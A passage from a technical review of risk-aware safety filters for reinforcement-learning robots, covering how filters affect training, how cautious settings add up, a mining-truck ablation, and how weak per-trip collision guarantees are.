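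The theorem extends an algorithm's existing convergence guarantee to training with the filter. TD3 with neural networks has no such guarantee, so the failed TD3 runs do not contradict the theorem. The theorem also does not cover how long convergence takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found practical support for the requirement to deploy the policy with the filter it was trained with. They flew a small drone with a predictive filter, which predicts several steps ahead instead of using a barrier. A PPO controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with it flew more smoothly.

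Oh and colleagues tested their approach with a simulated car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning problems. In Goal, the car drives to a target among four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square of walls. They ran SAC with five seeds and two learned filters. One relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of an emergency policy, and allows it only if the car comes to a safe stop.

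No violations occurred with the simulating filter in either task. Some occurred with the network-based filter, but fewer than with plain SAC or CPO, a method that limits average cost. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as with the other methods, and training returns varied little between seeds. SAC converged much faster with the simulating filter than without a filter on Circle, but at about the same speed on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped more on Circle because driving fast near walls leads to more unsafe exploration, which the filter removes.

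The absence of violations covers only the training of the task policy, not that of the emergency policy, which took another 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator at every decision, and nobody has shown that the filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. On Circle, training with this filter gave a higher return than plain SAC. The theorem cannot explain this. A filter never adds options, so plain SAC must have stopped at a worse policy than the best available to it.

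### When the risk signal changes during training

The theorem assumes the filter does not change over time. A risk signal may break this assumption, depending on what makes the signal change.

A risk signal can vary from state to state without destabilizing learning, as long as it is a fixed function of the state. The policy can also choose the risk level β itself, because we can treat the nominal action and β as one larger action. The rule that turns this pair into an executed action stays fixed even when the policy's choice of β changes, so the environment stays the same. The critic must then take β as an input, or the same proposed action would appear to have different effects at different times. The result is the best policy within the permitted range of β, but the theorem's guarantee of zero failures does not carry over, because a CVaR constraint allows some failures.

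A signal that the agent learns during training changes the environment. Suppose the filter uses β = 0.1 and its estimate of σ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s as data arrive. At 2 m, the filter used to change a proposal of −3 m/s to −1.12 m/s, and now changes it to −1.82 m/s. An old record in the replay buffer that pairs this proposal with a movement of 11 cm in 0.1 seconds is now wrong, because the same proposal would move the robot 18 cm.

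Storing the executed action avoids this, since the world's response to −1.12 m/s has not changed. The learner must still use the current filter when it estimates the value of the next state. An on-policy algorithm has to store the nominal action, but it discards old data after each update, so changing the signal only between updates is enough. If the reward includes a penalty on corrections, the stored penalties also become outdated and the learner must recompute them.

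If the designer freezes the signal, the theorem applies from then on. What the agent learned before the freeze serves as a starting guess, and the frozen filter limits how good the final policy can be. A signal that settles gradually but never stops changing needs a different proof, such as the one with two learning speeds that Lin and colleagues give for Q-SCC.

The methods of Cheng and Emam both refit their Gaussian processes during training, which changed the filter, but most of their runs still converged. Neither paper includes a run with the uncertainty estimate frozen, so it is unknown how much the changing filter hindered learning.

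Another experiment by Emam and colleagues shows how closely a learned policy can depend on its filter. They trained the wheeled robot with one arrangement of obstacles and tested it with 200 others, which changed the filter's constraints. The policy trained with the ordinary filter reached the goal in 21% of tests, and the one trained through the differentiable filter in 17%. The success rate rose to 63% when they left future corrections out of the critic's targets, so that the critic learned the task as if there were no obstacles ahead. Training without obstacles or a filter gave 81%. The constraints changed suddenly and the policies had no further training, so a slow drift should do less damage.

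### The missing test of the risk signal

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a risk signal on learning stability. Cheng, Emam, Oh and their colleagues compared learning curves with and without a filter, or with and without a gradient through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues varied the filter's placement and the penalty. Work on risk signals has mostly measured other outcomes, such as the success rate of finished policies in the DiffCVaR ablation. Zhang does not report the size of the effect of tail sampling, and the signal in CBF-RL's ablation does not include a probability.

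A direct test would be to train the same learner behind the same filter with β fixed at several values, with β learned, and with σ either learned during training or frozen at its final value. One would then report the number of steps needed to reach a given return and the spread over seeds.

In the wall example, if early proposals are spread evenly between −3 and 3 m/s, the filter at 2 m corrects 17% of them when β = 1, 31% when β = 0.1 and 39% when β = 0.01. This suggests that fixing β at a lower, more cautious risk level causes more action aliasing, which should slow down a learner like TD3 unless a penalty on corrections makes up for the lost gradient.

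## Conservativeness and what the probability guarantees cover

A cautious β slows the robot down as well as lengthening training. Conservativeness is the performance a robot loses by avoiding actions that would have been safe enough. Designers accept some of this loss on purpose, but much of it comes from several modest precautions that all tighten the same constraint.

### How precautions add up

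In the table, the robot is 2 m from an obstacle whose random motion has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 m/s. The first row shows a filter with α = 1 per second that uses only the mean. Each later row adds one precaution to those above it.

| Precaution added | Speed limit towards the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m/s |
| CVaR at β = 0.1 | 1.12 m/s |
| The same β shared among three obstacles | 0.89 m/s |
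| Safety margin of 0.2 m | 0.69 m/s |
| Wasserstein radius of 0.01 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| α lowered to 0.5 per second | must retreat at 0.51 m/s |

No single row looks extreme, but together the precautions force the robot to back away from an obstacle 2 m away and let it stand still only at 3 m or more. The precautions also make each other more restrictive. The Wasserstein radius reduces the allowed speed by ρ/β, which would be 0.01 m/s with β = 1 but is 0.3 m/s once each obstacle's share of β is 0.033. Lowering α halves the speed that distance allows but leaves the deductions for noise unchanged.

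Dividing β among obstacles relies on the union bound, which adds their failure probabilities as though no two failures ever coincided. If three people walk as a group and tend to turn together, the true probability that at least one steps in front of the robot may be close to the probability for one person, in which case most of the extra caution is unnecessary.

CVaR is a stricter substitute for a chance constraint. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) uses it because a chance constraint makes the filter's optimisation non-convex and intractable. With Gaussian noise and β = 0.1, a chance constraint that allowed the full 10% probability of violation would permit 1.36 m/s, compared with 1.12 m/s under CVaR.

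The choice of h can also exclude safe positions. According to *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), building one valid barrier over a complicated set of constraints scales poorly or introduces conservatism. For example, if a robot is at distances h₁ and h₂ from two walls that meet in a corner, a common way to combine the distances into one smooth barrier is −log(exp(−h₁) + exp(−h₂)). This barrier reaches zero when both distances are 0.69 m, so the robot cannot enter the corner even though it could stand there safely. The set-based method keeps the exact shape of the safe set and uses one parameter to control how quickly the system may approach the boundary.

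When a cautious policy is combined with the filter, the robot moves at the lower of the policy's proposed speed and the filter's limit. A filter that permits 0.89 m/s therefore does not slow a policy that never exceeds 0.5 m/s. But the two may restrict speed in different places, and the robot is then slow in all of them.

### When caution leaves no permitted action

The robot between two people, with 1 m free on either side, had no permitted action at β = 0.01. With α = 1 per second and σ = 0.5 m/s, the two safety constraints conflict once β falls below about 0.058, and the robot's action then depends on how the filter penalises slack.

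If the penalty is proportional to the slack, moving away from one person reduces the penalty by exactly as much as moving towards the other increases it. The total penalty is then the same for every velocity between the two conflicting limits, and the filter passes any proposed velocity in that range unchanged. At β = 0.01 the range is ±0.33 m/s, and at β = 0.001 it is ±0.68 m/s. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the robot's top speed between two people from 0.12 to 0.68 m/s.

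A heavy penalty on the square of the slack avoids this, but the filter then splits the violation evenly, and the policy has almost no effect on the robot's action. If one person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot backs away at only 0.25 m/s. Lowering β further doesn't change this speed.

Infeasibility is also hard to diagnose while the robot is running. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which describes the switching filter of Chang and colleagues, notes that at 20–50 decisions per second a solver often returns the same "infeasible" status whether no permitted action exists or the solver stopped before it found the best one. An engineer therefore can't tell from a log of infeasible steps whether to relax the risk level or use a faster computer.

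### A mining truck and one variance term

Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, tested several filters on a simulated 45-tonne mining truck with six driven wheels. An ordinary controller without reinforcement learning steers the truck along a path. The barrier limits the sideslip angle (the angle between the truck's heading and its direction of motion) to 8.6 degrees. Their own filter uses CVaR at β = 0.05 and updates its noise estimate from its prediction errors.

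Liao and Yang's first test, a double lane change on a road with uneven grip, included a case in which extra caution did harm. With a filter designed for worst-case errors, the vehicle's peak yaw rate (speed of turning) was 26.4 degrees per second, compared with 16.5 with a plain filter that ignored uncertainty. The vehicle also strayed much further from the path, by 19.4 m on average (root mean square) instead of 2.3 m. Its peak sideslip was slightly lower, at 18.2 degrees instead of 20.5, but both values were far over the limit. They say the filter did poorly because the worst-case assumption left too few permitted actions. On a winding, slippery road, however, the worst-case filter did at least as well as the plain one on all three measures.

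They then changed one component of their own filter at a time on the slippery road.

| Variant | Peak sideslip | Path error | Steps with the filter active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.15° | 1.21 m | 71.2% |
| Load variance added | 2.17° | 1.25 m | 69.4% |
| CVaR removed | 2.41° | 1.87 m | 79.9% |
| Noise estimate fixed | 1.85° | 86.80 m | 100% |

The load variance term accounts for uncertainty about the weight on each wheel. As this weight approaches zero, h becomes extremely sensitive to it, so the term can grow until the constraint is infeasible. Liao and Yang leave the term out and argue that the learned noise estimate already covers its effects.

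Keeping the term worsened the peak sideslip by only 0.02 degrees and raised the path error by 3%. Liao and Yang conclude that the term increases conservatism with negligible benefit. The path error weakly supports this conclusion, but the filter was active less often with the term. They report only one value per variant and kept the load within 30% of normal, where the term does not grow large.

A sign error makes the ablation harder to interpret. Liao and Yang correctly derive a constraint that subtracts κσ, but their printed optimisation problem adds it. With the printed sign, more uncertainty loosens the constraint. That would explain why the filter acted less often when they added variance and more often when they removed CVaR, but not why sideslip was higher without CVaR.

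In the last row, the truck had the lowest sideslip because it hardly turned. It drove in a nearly straight line and strayed 87 m from the winding path. The barrier limits sideslip but not position, so the filter classified this as safe, although a truck that far off its path on a real mine road would probably have hit something.

### Caution that depends on the obstacle

Lowering α or β makes the robot slower around every obstacle, including a wall it could touch without harm. *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (Bahati, Bena and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer set the level of caution separately for each point on an obstacle's surface.

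The method first computes h from a map of the occupied space. h is zero on every obstacle surface and satisfies Poisson's equation, Δh = f, in the free space between obstacles, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives and f is a negative function. h resembles the height of a membrane that is pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up from below. The method then computes a guidance field v, which assigns a vector to every point in free space. On an obstacle's surface, v points straight away from the obstacle with a strength b that the designer chooses. Each component of v satisfies Laplace's equation, Δv = 0, in the free space, which extends the field smoothly from the surfaces.

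The filter replaces the gradient of h with this field and requires

v · u ≥ −αh

At an obstacle's surface, v and the gradient of h point in the same direction, so the constraint still implies Nagumo's condition and the robot cannot enter the obstacle. Away from the surface, a stronger field makes the filter intervene earlier. In one example, Bahati and colleagues label objects in a camera image and use strengths of 1 for a wall, 3 for a chair and 6 for a person. As a simplification, suppose h is the distance to the obstacle and the field keeps its surface strength. With α = 1 per second, the speed limits at 2 m are then 2 m/s for the wall, 0.67 m/s for the chair and 0.33 m/s for the person.

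Using a single h for the whole map also avoids conflict between the constraints for two people. Where the two people's fields cancel, the constraint becomes 0 ≥ −αh, which any velocity satisfies in a safe state. The filter then briefly does not limit the robot's speed, and it must correct the robot quickly as it moves away from that point. The proof for this simple case therefore assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly. Bahati and colleagues extend the method to robots that control acceleration.

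The "risk" here is a priority that the designer assigns, with no failure probability attached. Poor assignments can add conservativeness. For uncertain surfaces, Bahati and colleagues set the priority to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the point is occupied. A surface point that is probably a sensor error, with p = 0.1, gets more room than a real wall with p = 0.9. They show the resulting zones and paths in figures but don't measure travel time or any other downside of caution, and they leave closed-loop hardware tests to future work.

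### Why measures of conservativeness disagree

Researchers measure lost performance in several ways, and each can mislead.

| Measure | Example | Source of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Time on successful trips | Wang and colleagues | Leaves out the trips that failed |
| Closest distance to an obstacle | Chang and colleagues | Also depends on the route and the crowd |
| Steps with the filter active | Liao and Yang | Also depends on the nominal controller |
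| Path error | Liao and Yang | Counts a necessary detour as a loss |

The share of steps on which a filter is active is of little use for comparing how conservative filters are unless the nominal controller is the same. With the same filter at the wall, a policy that proposes 3 m/s needs correcting at every step, while one that proposes 0.8 m/s may never need it.

Travel time is a more direct measure, but averaging over successful trips favours methods that fail on the difficult ones. In Wang and colleagues' harder test, with a crowd of 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR averaged 16.25 seconds per successful trip and succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, while the CVaR filter with a fixed risk level averaged 6.76 seconds and succeeded in 40.4%. If DiffCVaR had also averaged 6.76 seconds on easy trips making up 40.4% of episodes, its other successful trips would have averaged about 24 seconds. The robot can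 cross the square in 8 seconds at top speed, so caution probably explains at least some of the difference.

A fairer comparison would hold the violation rate equal. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) comes close to this by comparing two controllers for a simple linear system. One plans 12 steps ahead with fixed settings, while the other plans one step ahead and uses reinforcement learning to estimate later costs and adjust each barrier's decay rate. Both violated a constraint in roughly 0.1% of cases and had similar total costs, so learning the decay rates brought no obvious loss of safety or performance. The learned controller needed almost a hundred times less computing time.

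### The guarantee for a whole trip

Even a filter that sacrifices much performance may guarantee very little over a whole trip. Wang and colleagues prove that if the total risk level over all obstacles is at most β at every step, then

P(no collision in K steps) ≥ (1 − β)^K

The bound adds the obstacles' violation probabilities at each step, then multiplies the probabilities of getting through successive steps, each conditional on the robot having been safe so far. A tighter version replaces each obstacle's β with the exact Gaussian violation probability, Φ(−κ(β)).

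In the crowd test, the total was 0.5 for three obstacles, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The average successful trip took 6.86 seconds, or 69 steps. If the obstacles share the total equally, the tighter bound works out as follows:

1. Each obstacle gets β = 0.5/3 = 0.167.
2. The noise multiplier is κ(0.167) = 0.250/0.167 = 1.50 standard deviations.
3. The violation probability for one obstacle is at most Φ(−1.50) = 0.067.
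4. For three obstacles it is at most 3 × 0.067 = 0.20 per step.
5. The probability of completing 69 steps safely is at least (1 − 0.20)⁶⁹, or about 2 in 10 million.

The simple bound gives 0.5⁶⁹, about 2 × 10⁻²¹. With the ablation's 14.42-second trip time, even the tighter bound falls to about 1 in 100 trillion. DiffCVaR's 97% success rate is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does almost nothing to explain.

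The bound is so low because it counts every breach of the barrier condition as a possible collision. It also assumes that all three constraints are at their limits at every step, although in practice the robot often has some margin.

To guarantee a 95% chance of completing 69 steps under the simple bound, the total β must be 1 − 0.95^(1/69) = 0.00074, or 0.00025 per obstacle, which raises the multiplier to 3.74.

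| | Total β | Multiplier κ | Speed deducted at σ = 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd test | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.30 m/s |
| 95% by the tighter bound | 0.0020 | 3.48 | 0.70 m/s |
| 95% by the simple bound | 0.00074 | 3.74 | 0.75 m/s |

Cutting β by a factor of almost 700 tightens the constraint by only 0.45 m/s, because Gaussian tails are thin. For a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, this is substantial but tolerable in open space. In a crowd, the tighter constraints conflict more often. With α = 1 per second, a robot between two people would need 0.75 m free on each side to stand still, instead of 0.30 m.

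Liao and Yang's guarantee has the same problem. Their filter limits the violation probability to about 2% per step, and their bound for a whole run adds up these probabilities. At 20 steps per second, the sum passes 100% after 2.6 seconds, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. They saw no violations in their simulations and take this as evidence that the real risk is much lower. A few runs can make this plausible for the simulated conditions, but they don't guarantee it.

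### What the trip bound assumes

Even the stricter settings give a 95% guarantee only if the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem does not cover steps where the filter uses slack, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many such steps occurred.

The theorem also sums risk over every obstacle, but the program constrains only the nearest three, so a fourth person who is almost as close can walk into the robot without violating any constraint. Covering all 20 obstacles with the same 95% guarantee would raise the multiplier from 3.74 to 4.19, which would reduce speed by another 0.09 m/s at σ = 0.2 m/s. It would also increase the number of constraints from nine to 60.

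Errors in the noise model matter more. If the designer sets the multiplier to 3.74 and the real standard deviation is 50% larger than assumed, the guaranteed chance of completing the trip falls from 95% to about 26%. The shape of the distribution matters even more than its width, because few data sets contain enough events with a probability of 0.00025, or one in 4,000, to check it. If the designer trusts only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality requires a multiplier of about 64, which no robot in a crowd could satisfy.

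Sampling the noise avoids choosing a distribution but needs a lot of data. Airaldi and colleagues divide the permitted risk for a whole trip evenly among its steps, so a 5% risk over 30 steps allows each step a 0.17% probability of failure. By their formula for convex problems, a controller that plans one step ahead with two control inputs would need about 10,700 noise samples per decision to meet this limit with 99.9% confidence. They used 32 and describe the formula as conservative. With 32 samples, it guarantees only that the probability of failure per step is below 31%, at 95% confidence. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the 0.1% violation rate they observed, which is also an experimental result.

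Finally, the DiffCVaR filter checks its constraints only every 0.1 seconds. The theorem assumes that if the barrier condition holds with a certain probability at the start of a step, it holds throughout the step with at least that probability. Wang and colleagues justify this for short steps by limiting how fast H = dh/dt + αh can change. But if H can fall at a rate L, it must start at LΔt or higher to stay non-negative. When a constraint is exactly at its limit, H starts above zero with only the required probability, so it starts above LΔt with less than that, however short the step is. The simple bound leaves some room because it uses β instead of the smaller Gaussian probability. With the crowd test's settings and σ = 0.2 m/s, it allows H to fall by about 0.11 m/s within a step. Adding LΔt to the constraint as a margin would remove the problem but reduce speed further.
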